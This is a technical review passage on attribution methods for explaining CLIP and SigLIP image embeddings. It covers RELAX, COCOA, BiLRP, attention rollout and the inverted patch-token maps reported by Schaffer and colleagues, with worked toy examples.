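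The results of Moeller and colleagues suggest that cancellation is common. In COCO pictures with two different objects that the caption also names, attributions between one object's name and the other object's box were negative in 65.6% of cases. When they replaced an object in 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one, the attribution to the original object's box fell 95.2% of the time. Their method may have an advantage here because it subtracts the embedding of a padding-only text, which should remove some of what all captions have in common. An average cosine of 0.59 between mostly unrelated class names suggests that much of the overlap has little to do with meaning.

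The remedy that Bilgiç and colleagues propose, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), changes the text vector before computing the map. It starts with a list of distractors, texts whose influence one wants to remove. A greedy procedure picks the distractor that overlaps most with the query, subtracts the query's projection onto it, and repeats with the remainder. After each pick it recomputes the projection onto all the chosen distractors together. If their vectors are the columns of a matrix $D$, the result is

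$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{t}-D\,(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top\,\mathbf{t},$$

rescaled to length one. With "dog" as the only distractor, the cat query becomes $\mathbf{n}$, and the inherited part of the map is gone. Bilgiç and colleagues applied OSP with five attribution methods and three models, including diffusion models that generate images, and report consistent improvements.

The projection also changes correct queries. If the query is "dog" and the distractor is "cat", the same arithmetic turns $\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}$ into $0.8\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}-0.6\,\mathbf{n}$. The value of the patch on the dog's head falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and regions absent from the dog map can now appear because of $\mathbf{n}$. A long list of similar distractors may remove most of the original query. The outcome depends on the list, and nobody knows in advance which texts to include for an unfamiliar image. The argument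 also assumes linearity, which several of the methods satisfy only approximately because they discard negative values.

A more basic difficulty is that a map for "cat" that highlights a dog may be correct. CLIP gives the dog photograph some score for "cat", and if the dog raises that score, a faithful map should highlight it. It would be a mistake, though, to read the map as evidence that the model found a cat. After OSP, the map explains the similarity to $\mathbf{r}$, a number that the model never uses to match the image with the word "cat". To explain why CLIP scored "dog" higher, it is probably better to map the difference between the two scores. This needs no list, and the gradient of the difference is $J^\top(\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{cat}})$, so whatever the two texts share cancels.

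### What a perfect explanation would leave out

Even if a future method gave the right number for every patch, word and pair in the score of 0.27 between the dog photograph and "a dog on grass", it would give only locations. It would not identify which visual features the encoder responded to there.

Most of the image embedding would also remain unexplained. The embedding has length one, and its component along the text vector has length 0.27, which accounts for $0.27^2$, or about 7%, of the embedding's squared length. The other 93% lies in directions that don't affect this score, so a photograph of another breed, with no board in it, could have a very different embedding and the same score of 0.27.

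Explaining the scores of more captions would cover more directions, but only those for which someone writes a caption and the text encoder produces a distinct vector. If the text encoder gives "left sphere" and "sphere" almost the same vector, a map for either caption won't show whether the image encoder encodes the sphere's position.

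## Explaining an image embedding without a text

Some uses of an image encoder involve no text. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that takes a CT scan of a liver and finds similar scans in a database. Its encoder was trained on unlabelled scans to give two altered copies of the same scan similar vectors, so there is no score for a caption or class to explain.

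Attribution methods explain a single number, but CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder outputs 512. A map for any one of them would be hard to interpret because nobody knows what the individual numbers stand for. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) contrast this with a classifier, where every output belongs to a known class and the user can choose which class to explain.

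The problem is worse for CLIP and SigLIP, because their training losses depend on the embeddings only through dot products. Rotating every image and text vector by the same matrix $Q$ changes the coordinates but not the scores, since $(Q\mathbf{u})\cdot(Q\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. The loss is therefore the same for either set of coordinates, and a map for the 37th coordinate would explain a number that is largely an accident of training.

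### Label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar get to a usable target by way of the classifier. Instead of explaining only its top class, one could make a map for every class and add the maps up, each weighted by the probability of its class. They do the same with an embedding $f(x)$, using the coordinates themselves as weights. If $a_i(F,x)$ is the score that some attribution method gives region $i$ when the target is $F$, the combined score is

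$$b_i=\sum_k f_k(x)\,a_i(f_k,x).$$

That would take 512 maps per picture. But many attribution methods, including integrated gradients, are linear in the target, so the sum can move inside:

$$b_i=a_i(g_x,x),\qquad g_x(\tilde x)=\sum_k f_k(x)\,f_k(\tilde x)=f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, which stays fixed, and $\tilde x$ is each altered version that the attribution method tries. The explanation target is the inner product of their embeddings, so a single attribution map is enough. Rotating the coordinates does not change the inner product, so the arbitrary choice of axes no longer matters.

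Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by noting that in many networks an inactive neuron outputs zero, so it drops out of the sum. The weights also work for CLIP, whose coordinates can be negative. If a region makes a negative coordinate more negative, its score for that coordinate is negative. Multiplying that score by the negative weight makes it positive, so the region counts as contributing to the embedding.

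If the underlying method has the completeness property, the label-free scores have a version of it too:

$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-b_0.$$

For integrated gradients, $b_0$ is the inner product of the photograph's embedding with the baseline's. CLIP embeddings have length one, so the regions' scores add up to one minus the cosine between the embeddings of the photograph and the baseline, such as a black image. If that cosine were 0.6, the scores would add up to 0.4.

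In an invented example, an encoder outputs two numbers, and the embedding is the sum of the contributions of three image regions. The embedding of the dog photograph is $(3,0)+(0,1)+(0,2)=(3,3)$. Each region's label-free score is the inner product of its contribution with $(3,3)$.

| Region | Contribution | Label-free score | Score for the text direction $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | $(3,0)$ | 9 | 3 |
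| Grass | $(0,1)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Board | $(0,2)$ | 6 | 0 |

The label-free scores sum to 18, the squared length of $(3,3)$. A caption whose vector points along $(1,0)$ would give a map that highlights only the dog, even though the board and the grass together contribute half of the total.

### Where the gradient is zero

Plain gradients fail completely when the target is the cosine between the original and the altered embedding, though this target seems natural because CLIP compares embeddings by their cosine. At the original photograph the cosine is 1, its maximum, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its maximum.

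The same result follows from the gradient of the image-text score, $J^\top\mathbf{t}$, by putting the image's own embedding $\mathbf{u}$ in place of the text vector:

$$J^\top\mathbf{u}=\tfrac12\nabla_x\lVert\mathbf{u}(x)\rVert^2=0,$$

since the length of $\mathbf{u}$ is always one. Grad-ECLIP begins with a gradient of the score, so giving it the image embedding instead of a caption would produce a blank map. Leaving out the normalisation doesn't help much. The gradient of the plain inner product is $\tfrac12\nabla_x\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$, which picks out the pixels that make the embedding longer or shorter, and CLIP throws the length away before it compares anything.

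Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it collects gradients along the path from the black image to the photograph, where the cosine similarity is still below its maximum. NIB would work for the same reason, since it does this at a hidden layer.

One could also compare the photograph with a second view of it, such as a slightly different crop, so that the cosine is less than 1. The gradient is then no longer zero in general, but another zero turns up. Doubling the embedding doesn't change its cosine with anything, and for any function $c$ with that property

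$$\sum_k f_k\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial f_k}=0.$$

Methods that multiply activations by gradients therefore begin with scores that cancel out. This matters for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value back through the network, dividing it up at each layer while keeping the total constant. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem inside the network, where the output of normalisation layers also doesn't depend on the scale of their input. They applied LRP without special rules for normalisation layers to five vision transformers that merge patches between stages, and the total either fell to exactly zero or grew several times over.

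The maps still looked fine because a map that sums to zero has a highest point, which was often on the object. Nishankar and colleagues add a guard for the normalisation layers and apply the repaired method to self-supervised objectives and CLIP's image-text score. They also point out that on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame gets a nearly perfect score in the pointing game. This concern applies to much of the evidence in this field.

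### RELAX and REPEAT

Masking needs no gradients, so the maximum at the original photograph is harmless. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapted the random masks of RISE to embeddings. They flip a coin for each cell of a coarse grid, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, which gives a mask $M_n$ with values between 0 and 1. They then multiply the image by the mask, run the encoder, and take the cosine $s_n$ between the masked embedding and the original one. After $N$ masks, pixel $i$ gets

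$$\bar R_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N s_n\,M_{n,i}.$$

A pixel scores highly if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible.

On average, $\bar R_i$ equals the product of the means of $s$ and $M_i$ plus their covariance, and only the covariance depends on the pixel's importance. Suppose masks show each pixel half the time and the similarity averages 0.80. A pixel with no effect on the embedding then scores 0.40. If the similarity averages 0.82 when another pixel is visible and 0.78 when it is hidden, that pixel scores 0.41. A RELAX map therefore consists of small differences added to a large constant, and software that stretches the colour scale hides the constant.

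This makes the number of masks important. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error stays below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2},$$

and report that their 3,000 masks keep it below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their formula doesn't give that. For an error of 0.01 it requires about 26,500 masks, and 3,000 guarantee only about 0.03. (The proof also assumes similarities between 0 and 1. If they could go down to −1, as CLIP's can in principle, the bound would need four times as many masks.) The bound is a worst case, so the real error should be smaller, but in the example above the standard error with 3,000 masks would still be about 0.0075, against a difference of 0.01 between the pixel that matters and the one that doesn't. Much of this noise comes from how often the masks happened to show each pixel, and subtracting the average similarity from every $s_n$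 before averaging would remove most of it.

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty,

$$\bar U_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N (s_n-\bar R_i)^2\,M_{n,i},$$

on the idea that similarities which vary a lot make the importance less trustworthy. In a photograph of two birds, three encoders all gave the large bird in front high importance and low uncertainty, but disagreed about the small one behind it. It isn't obvious that the formula captures the idea, though. If every masked image had a similarity of exactly 0.8, no pixel would have any influence and nothing would be uncertain, yet with on-off masks each pixel would get $0.5\times(0.8-0.4)^2=0.08$.

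In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to RELAX's uncertainty, which is that it measures how precise a pixel's importance score is, while users want to know whether the pixel is important. If every pixel scoring above 2 counts as important, then two pixels with scores of $5.6\pm0.1$ and $5.6\pm1.2$ are both almost certainly important, even though the second score is much less precise.

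The method runs RELAX ten times, with new masks each time. In each resulting map, a pixel counts as important if its score is above the map's average. $\bar p_i$ is the share of maps in which pixel $i$ is important, with each of those maps weighted by the pixel's score relative to the map's maximum. The pixel's uncertainty is $\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)$, so a pixel that is above the threshold in some maps and below it in others is rated as uncertain.

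The weighting partly undoes this. A pixel that passes in all ten maps at half the maximum score has $\bar p_i=0.5$ and gets the highest possible uncertainty, although the ten maps agree about it. With RELAX as the base method, the effect is probably mild, because the large constant keeps most weights close to one. Any such repetition also measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the masks. The ten maps differ only because their masks differ, so with enough masks they would all agree and nearly every pixel would become certain, whatever the encoder does.

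As a check, Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the uncertainty maps from trained networks with those from networks with randomised weights. A positive score means the trained network's maps are less scattered. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, REPEAT scored 0.48 for a ResNet-50 and 0.13 for a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels. RELAX scored −0.08 and −0.07, and the gradient methods did worse still. REPEAT's much lower score for the transformer is the relevant one for CLIP and SigLIP.

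### The part that all images share

So far the two-number encoder has been rather convenient. Suppose it adds the same vector $(0,10)$ to every image it processes. The dog photograph's embedding becomes $(3,13)$, and the label-free scores become

$$\text{dog: }3\times3=9,\qquad\text{grass: }1\times13=13,\qquad\text{board: }2\times13=26.$$

The board now ranks first and the dog last, although the regions and the differences between this photograph and any other are unchanged. The grass and the board gained because their contributions happen to point in the same direction as a component that every image shares.

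Real encoders may well behave like this to some degree. Bilgiç and colleagues found that the text vectors of mostly unrelated class names overlap heavily, and image embeddings could also have a large common part. Cosine similarity with masking is less affected by such a common part. In the example, removing the dog lowers the cosine the most with or without the constant, but the constant shrinks the drop from 0.29 to 0.026. A method such as RELAX then has a much weaker signal under the same sampling noise.

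The remedy is to compare the photograph with a chosen set of other photographs, called a foil. If the foil is a large set of random photographs with an average embedding of $(0,10)$, subtracting that average from the target vector gives $(3,13)-(0,10)=(3,3)$, and the scores return to 9, 3 and 6. The scores depend on the foil. A foil of other dog photographs averaging $(3,10)$ would leave $(0,3)$, with scores of 0, 3 and 6. The dog's score of 0 is correct here, since the dog doesn't distinguish this photograph from other pictures of dogs.

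Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, build the foil into a method called COCOA. They also replace the photograph's own embedding with a *corpus*, a set of images that the user picks, such as a hundred pictures of dogs. With unit-length embeddings, a corpus $C$ and a foil $V$, the target is

$$\gamma(\tilde x)=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{u}(\tilde x)\cdot\mathbf{u}(c)-\frac1{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf{u}(\tilde x)\cdot\mathbf{u}(v)=\mathbf{u}(\tilde x)\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{u}}_C-\bar{\mathbf{u}}_V).$$

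The map shows which regions move the embedding towards the average corpus image and away from the average foil image. Any attribution method will do, and plain gradients work again, because the photograph no longer sits at the target's maximum. (Adding a foil while keeping the photograph as its own corpus is a half-measure in this respect. Since $J^\top\mathbf{u}=0$, the gradient is $-J^\top\bar{\mathbf{u}}_V$, so it shows only what moves the embedding away from the foil.)

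Lin and colleagues tested the method on three encoders trained without text: SimCLR on ImageNet, SimSiam on the small images of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained to find abnormalities in X-rays. The corpus was 100 images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. They first ran insertion and deletion tests that measured changes in $\gamma$, and they concede that COCOA's success there is unsurprising. In a second set of tests, they measured changes in the probability that a simple classifier on top of the embedding assigns to the corpus class. The results below are from this second set, for photographs that belong to that class, with insertion first (higher is better) and deletion second (lower is better).

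| Attribution method and target | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, label-free | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients, COCOA | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |
| Random masks, label-free (RELAX) | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.704 / 0.600 |
| Random masks, COCOA | 0.456 / 0.126 | 0.663 / 0.256 | 0.840 / 0.415 |
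| Random map | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

COCOA does better than the label-free target except on insertion for CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, where it scores 0.386 against 0.403, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. A corpus without a foil scored 0.355 there, so replacing the photograph with a corpus seems to have lowered the score, and adding the foil seems to have recovered part of the loss. On ImageNet, the foil alone and the corpus alone each raised insertion from 0.362 to 0.377, and the two together raised it to 0.422.

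These tests favour COCOA because it receives a hundred examples of the class on which it is scored, while the label-free target uses no class information. The gap becomes extreme when the corpus comes from a different class than the photograph. In that case, on the X-rays with random masks, COCOA's insertion score was 0.590, compared with 0.406 for a random map and 0.330 for the label-free map. The label-free map can still be correct about the embedding, because it is meant to explain the embedding itself, while the test measures how well a map finds regions that resemble the other class. COCOA can find those regions, but somebody first has to collect the corpus, which usually means labelling images.

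Lin and colleagues altered photographs and used each original as a single-image corpus. They then mapped the parts of the altered photograph that made its SimCLR embedding similar to the original's. For a springer spaniel, the map highlighted the face after flipping, cropping and colour changes, which were all used in SimCLR's training. After a 90-degree rotation, which was not used in training, the map highlighted the dog's body, and the classifier labelled the dog a llama.

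With CLIP, Lin and colleagues used captions in place of images. If the corpus is the caption "This is a photo of a dog" and the foil is the same caption with "cat", the target becomes

$$\mathbf{u}(\tilde x)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{cat}}),$$

the difference of two image-text scores. COCOA has then turned into an image-text explanation of the kind that the previous section recommended for the question of why CLIP preferred "dog" to "cat". The maps were tidy. They separated a bicycle from a car and a mountain from the clouds, where the label-free maps spread over both. But some of that tidiness comes from asking for less, since everything in the embedding that lies at right angles to $\mathbf{t}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{cat}}$ has dropped out. The evidence here is a handful of pictures, without measurements.

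With random masks, most of the computation goes into running the encoder on thousands of masked images. Once those embeddings are stored, a map for each new target takes only a few more dot products, whether the target is the photograph itself, a corpus with any foil, or a caption.

### Comparing two images

In a search by image, the system computes a similarity score between the query and each picture it returns. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) scores the regions of one item by comparing its embedding with that of a reference item. This is a first-order explanation, so it doesn't show which part of the reference item each region matches.

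Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, split the similarity over pairs of regions instead. For a linear encoder with matrix $W$, the split is exact:

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wx')=\sum_{i,i'}(W_{:,i}\cdot W_{:,i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'},$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the column of $W$ that multiplies input $i$. In the invented encoder, without the added constant, suppose a second photograph has a dog contributing $(2,0)$ and a shop sign contributing $(0,1)$. The similarity is $(3,3)\cdot(2,1)=9$. The two dogs account for 6 and the board and the sign for 2. The remaining 1 is a match between the grass and the sign, which reveals something that no single-image map did: this encoder has one coordinate for both grass and lettering and can't tell them apart.

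Comparing the photograph with itself breaks down the label-free scores in the same way. Of the grass's score of 3, only 1 comes from pairing the grass with itself, and the other 2 come from pairing it with the board.

For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues use LRP. Their method, BiLRP, makes one LRP map per coordinate of the embedding for each image, multiplies every entry of the first image's map by every entry of the second's, and adds up the results over the $h$ coordinates:

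$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x').$$

The integrated Jacobians of Moeller and colleagues, which pair patches with words, have the same form. With embeddings of 512 numbers, each pair of images needs 1,024 LRP runs. Eberle and colleagues shortened the computation by adding a layer that projects the output to fewer dimensions.

The pair scores are proven to add up to the similarity only for networks built from rectifiers (units that turn negative values into zero) with no bias terms. The proof does not cover CLIP's vision transformer, which uses softmax, layer normalisation and biases. BiLRP also has a setting, $\gamma$, that gives extra weight to positive connections. Eberle and colleagues found that values above zero gave better explanations than $\gamma=0, at which the method reduces to a product of second derivatives and inputs. When $\gamma$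 is above zero, however, the rule depends on the signs of individual weights, so rotating the embedding's coordinates can change the map even though every similarity stays the same. They applied BiLRP to the VGG-16 image classifier and to a model built for comparing scanned historical tables of astronomical data.

### Keeping enough of the picture

Few studies seem to have tested text-free attribution on encoders from 2025 or 2026. SimCLR, SimSiam and the networks in the *REPEAT* experiments are all older, and none of them learned from captions. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer from 2023, and several ImageNet classifiers, but not on CLIP or SigLIP.

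Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small part of the picture that is enough to keep the embedding where it was. It starts from a soft mask with values between 0 and 1 and builds a composite image, with the original pixels where the mask is high and replacement pixels elsewhere. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x))-g(x)\rVert^2\big]+\lambda\alpha.$$

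Here $g$ is the output to preserve, $\tilde x$ is the composite, $\mathcal{A}$ is a random mild alteration such as a crop or a change of colour, and $\alpha$ limits how much of the picture the mask may keep. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$, so it depends on the same cosine similarity that RELAX measures. For embeddings of any length, the squared distance has an advantage over the inner product because a constant shared by all images cancels. Removing the dog from the invented photograph moves the embedding by $(3,0)$, which gives a squared distance of 9. Removing the board gives 4, and removing the grass gives 1. All three distances are the same with or without the extra $(0,10)$.

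The method replaces the pixels outside the mask with a mix of a heavily blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the same photograph. The blur keeps the layout and rough colours, so a lawn outside the mask can still supply its green. The region inside the mask is therefore "enough" only in the sense that it adds the detail the encoder needs on top of a blurred picture. When two regions carry the same information, the method may keep only one, which shows that one suffices but not that the encoder ignored the other.

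When Trędowicz and colleagues changed only which output the mask had to preserve, they got different masks for a class probability, the [CLS] vector and the patch tokens of the same picture. Different architectures also often needed different regions to preserve the output about equally well. A map made for a classifier's top class is therefore a poor guide to what its embedding contains, and maps don't transfer well between encoders.

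### Attention maps

Attention weights provide a map without requiring a target. The encoder already computes them for every image, so one can look at which patches the [CLS] token weighted most in the last layer. By that layer, however, each patch token also contains information from other patches. Attention rollout is meant to account for this mixing by tracing the weights back through the layers.

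Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use it on the SigLIP encoder inside Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model. In each of the last $K$ layers, they average the attention maps of the most sharply focused heads, add the identity matrix to stand for the residual stream, and rescale every row to sum to one. Calling the result $\tilde A^{(\ell)}$, the rollout is the product

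$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde A^{(L-K+1)}.$$

The paper prints the factors in the opposite order, but the last layer has to come first if each row holds the weights of the token that receives information. If the last layer gives the token at the dog's ear a weight of 0.4, and the layer before it gives the board a weight of 0.3 in the ear's row, this route adds $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ to the board's score. Gemma's encoder cuts each $896\times896$ image into 4,096 patches, which the model pools into 256 visual tokens, so Yang and colleagues produce a separate map for each token.

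Rollout leaves out most of what the encoder does, including the value vectors and the MLPs. Adding the identity matrix treats a token's old content and the newly copied content as equally important, whatever their actual sizes. Rollout's entries are all positive, so no region can count against anything, and their total carries no information about the embedding. Rollout also depends on the architecture, and Nishankar and colleagues point out that it is undefined for encoders that restrict attention to local windows.

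SigLIP has no [CLS] token, but the learned query of its pooling step can be used instead. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this for SigLIP 2 to explain image-text scores, multiplying the pooling weights by a matrix that traces attention through the earlier layers. For a map without a text, people can also display the pooling weights directly.

*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) maps these weights for SigLIP on first-person video frames of hands at work. The weights were often concentrated on a few patches with unusually long vectors, frequently in plain background, and generally didn't follow the hands or the objects they were handling. The paper makes this comparison to present a new encoder, and supports it with pictures rather than measurements. Still, the pictures show how such a map can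 mislead. Most of the embedding may really come from the token at a patch of blank wall, but that token may hold information from anywhere in the frame.

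## Reading meaning from single image patches

If the token at a patch of blank wall can hold information from anywhere in the frame, it would help to read the token itself. Token decoding tries to do this by treating a patch token as if it were the model's final output vector. For CLIP the procedure is short:

1. Take the token $\mathbf{z}_i$ of patch $i$ after one of the last layers.
2. Apply the final layer normalisation and the projection matrix $W$, which CLIP itself applies only to [CLS].
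3. Compare the result with the text vector $\mathbf{t}$ for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog": $S_i=\cos\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i),\,\mathbf{t}\big)$.
4. Draw the 256 scores as a 16 by 16 map.

An image classifier has no text vectors, so researchers apply its output layer to each patch token and take the score for the correct class. In both cases, making the map requires one run of the encoder and no gradients or masks, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

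The idea comes from language models, where a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the "logit lens". A language model predicts the next word from every position in the text, so training fits its output layer to every token in the final layer. CLIP's training applies $W$ only to [CLS], and patch tokens affect the loss only through the information [CLS] later copies from them. The last layer processes patch tokens with its own key and value matrices, not $W$. Training therefore makes the tokens on the dog useful to the last layer, but doesn't require them to lie near the text vector for "dog".

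### Inverted maps

It might lie there anyway. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on 25 classifiers and 41 models trained on image-text pairs. They used PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, and counted a patch as part of the object if more than half of its pixels fell inside the outline. If $M$ is the set of object patches in an image and $M^c$ the set of all other patches, the two averages to compare are

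$$S_{\text{obj}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}S_i,\qquad S_{\text{bg}}=\frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i\notin M}S_i .$$

Suppose that, for "a photo of a dog", the patches on the dog average 0.15 and the grass and the board average 0.19. The map is then *inverted*, since it lights up everything except the dog. The alignment fraction $A$ is the share of images in a collection $\mathcal{I}$ with the expected order:

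$$A=\frac{\big|\{I\in\mathcal{I}:\ S_{\text{obj}}[I]>S_{\text{bg}}[I]\}\big|}{|\mathcal{I}|}.$$

Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. They normally decode the second-to-last layer because the loss acts on its patch tokens. Decoding the last layer instead does not change the category of any of these models.

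| Model | Training | $A$, second-to-last layer | $A$, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | class labels | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | class labels | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | class labels | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | image-text pairs | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| CLIP-L/14 | image-text pairs | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | image-text pairs | 22.5% | 14.6% |

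All 41 image-text models were inverted. They include 29 open reproductions of CLIP, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pairs, with $A$ between 2.0% and 13.8%. Schaffer and colleagues report that larger training sets and longer training lower $A$ further. The results roughly follow this pattern, with exceptions such as the ViT-L/14 models trained on 80 million pairs, where $A$ fell from 12.1% to 2.5%, then rose to 7.0% as training got longer.

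The SigLIP model in this table is a ViT-B/32 that the team trained with SigLIP's loss on a public set of 400 million pairs. They gave it a class token, which Google's SigLIP lacks. Its low $A$ shows that inversion doesn't require CLIP's softmax loss, but it is weak evidence about the released SigLIP encoders, which pool the last layer's patch tokens directly. The loss may still affect how strong the inversion is. A CLIP reproduction of the same shape, trained on the same data for about as long, had an $A$ of 5.7%, though the two runs probably also differed in optimiser settings such as weight decay.

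Nineteen classifiers were aligned, four were inverted and two were unexplainable. Two of the inverted classifiers were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. The other two were the tiny and small versions of DeiT, although the base version was aligned. Inverted classifiers can still be accurate, since the small DeiT got 90.6% of the images right, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary ViT-B/16.

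Token length doesn't explain it either. Vision transformers sometimes store information about the whole image in background patches, and those tokens become unusually long. But the cosine ignores length, and when Schaffer and colleagues used a cosine for DeiT-S too, its $A$ only moved from 1.4% to 1.3%. Registers are spare tokens that give the network another place to store this information. Adding them didn't determine the category of the DINOv2 classifiers, but this is weaker evidence about CLIP, because none of the image-text models in the comparison had registers. Background tokens in CLIP could still be inverted partly because they summarize the whole image.

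The two unexplainable models were the Large versions of DINOv2, with $A$ at 63.5% without registers and 41.1% with them. DINOv2's output layer takes [CLS] and the average of the patch tokens, so the team substituted each patch token for [CLS]. To check this substitution, they trained a second output layer that takes only [CLS], and the categories stayed the same. They also separated animals from other objects in the version without registers, and found that only the other objects were aligned in the last layer. A middling $A$ can therefore come from combining groups of classes that behave differently, and "unexplainable" is too strong a word for some of these models.

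The fraction depends only on which of two averages is larger, so an image with a gap of 0.001 counts as much as one with a gap of 0.1. The test also doesn't measure whether the grass matches "dog" better than it matches "cat". A map can still be informative when $A$ is low. At 2%, the map puts the dog and its surroundings in the same order in 98% of pictures, so reversing the colours would give a decent object finder. But a user with one map and an unfamiliar encoder can't tell whether to reverse them.

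### One answer, either kind of map

Experiments on synthetic images make it unlikely that evidence in the background explains inversion in general, though it may explain why grass patches match "dog", since grass is mild evidence of a dog. Schaffer and colleagues generated 20 by 20 pixel images of random noise, each with an 8 by 8 "object" in a random position. The noise is independent of the object, so the background holds no evidence about the object until attention copies some into it.

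For classifiers, the object belonged to one of 10 or 20 classes. For the image-text models, a vector that shared part of the object's content took the place of a caption. The team trained 12-layer vision transformers on 66 set-ups of the first kind and 81 of the second, three times each from different random starting points. (They left out 11 image-text runs that failed to converge.)

The setting with the largest effect was how much the object's pixel values varied compared with the background's. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background varied more, inverted when the object varied more, and in between when the two were similar. Image-text models tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when object and background were similar. It isn't clear what the corresponding ratio would be for photographs, so we can't use these trends to predict how a real encoder will behave.

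The variation between repeated runs is more informative. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, yet some were aligned and others inverted. In one image-text set-up, the three runs differed only in their random seed and produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model.

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a network with perfect answers. Their toy image is a row of $N$ numbers, one of which is the object, and the toy transformer has a single attention layer. For each class, the network turns the number at position $n$ into a positive value $e_n$, which is large if the number looks more like an object of that class than like background. The ideal classifier needs only each class's sum $v=\sum_n e_n$.

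1. Attention gives all tokens the same weight, and the value matrix multiplies what it copies by a constant, chosen so that every token receives $\alpha v$.
2. The class token starts with nothing in this coordinate and ends with $\alpha v$. Patch $n$ already holds $e_n$, and the residual stream keeps it, so the patch ends with $e_n+\alpha v$.
3. The output layer divides by $\alpha$. The class token then reads $v$, and patch $n$ reads $v+e_n/\alpha$.

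(The full version then takes a logarithm and adds a constant for the class. Neither step changes the order of the patches.)

The value of $\alpha$ makes no difference to the class token, so the loss can't favour one value over another. It makes all the difference to the map. Take three patches, with $e_n=8$ for the object and 1 for each of the two background patches:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
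|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| −1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.08 | 10.01 |

By the theorem, the object in a random image of this type scores higher on average than the background for every $\alpha>0$ and lower for every $\alpha\le-1$, and the difference approaches zero as $|\alpha|$ grows. The inversion is possible because the residual stream preserves the sign of a patch's own content, while the output layer is set up for content that has passed through the value matrix, which may have flipped its sign.

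The proof shows that the loss can leave the choice undetermined, but it doesn't explain the choice found in CLIP. In the proof, the loss also doesn't depend on the patch outputs. This is true of CLIP's last layer but not of its second-to-last layer, where most of the measurements were taken, so the proof doesn't strictly apply there.

### Repairing the map

Earlier work on CLIP mostly treated inverted maps as a defect. *CLIP Surgery* (2023) called the effect "opposite visualization". According to Schaffer and colleagues, it attributed the effect to self-attention linking regions with different meanings, and to training that gives individual patches no supervision. To fix this, it changes attention in the later layers to compare value vectors with each other, instead of queries with keys, so each patch gathers information mainly from patches with similar content.

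*MaskCLIP* (2022) makes a smaller change, known as the value bypass. In the last layer it skips the attention weights and sends each patch's own value vector straight to the output:

$$\mathbf{e}_i=W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(W_O W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i)\big).$$

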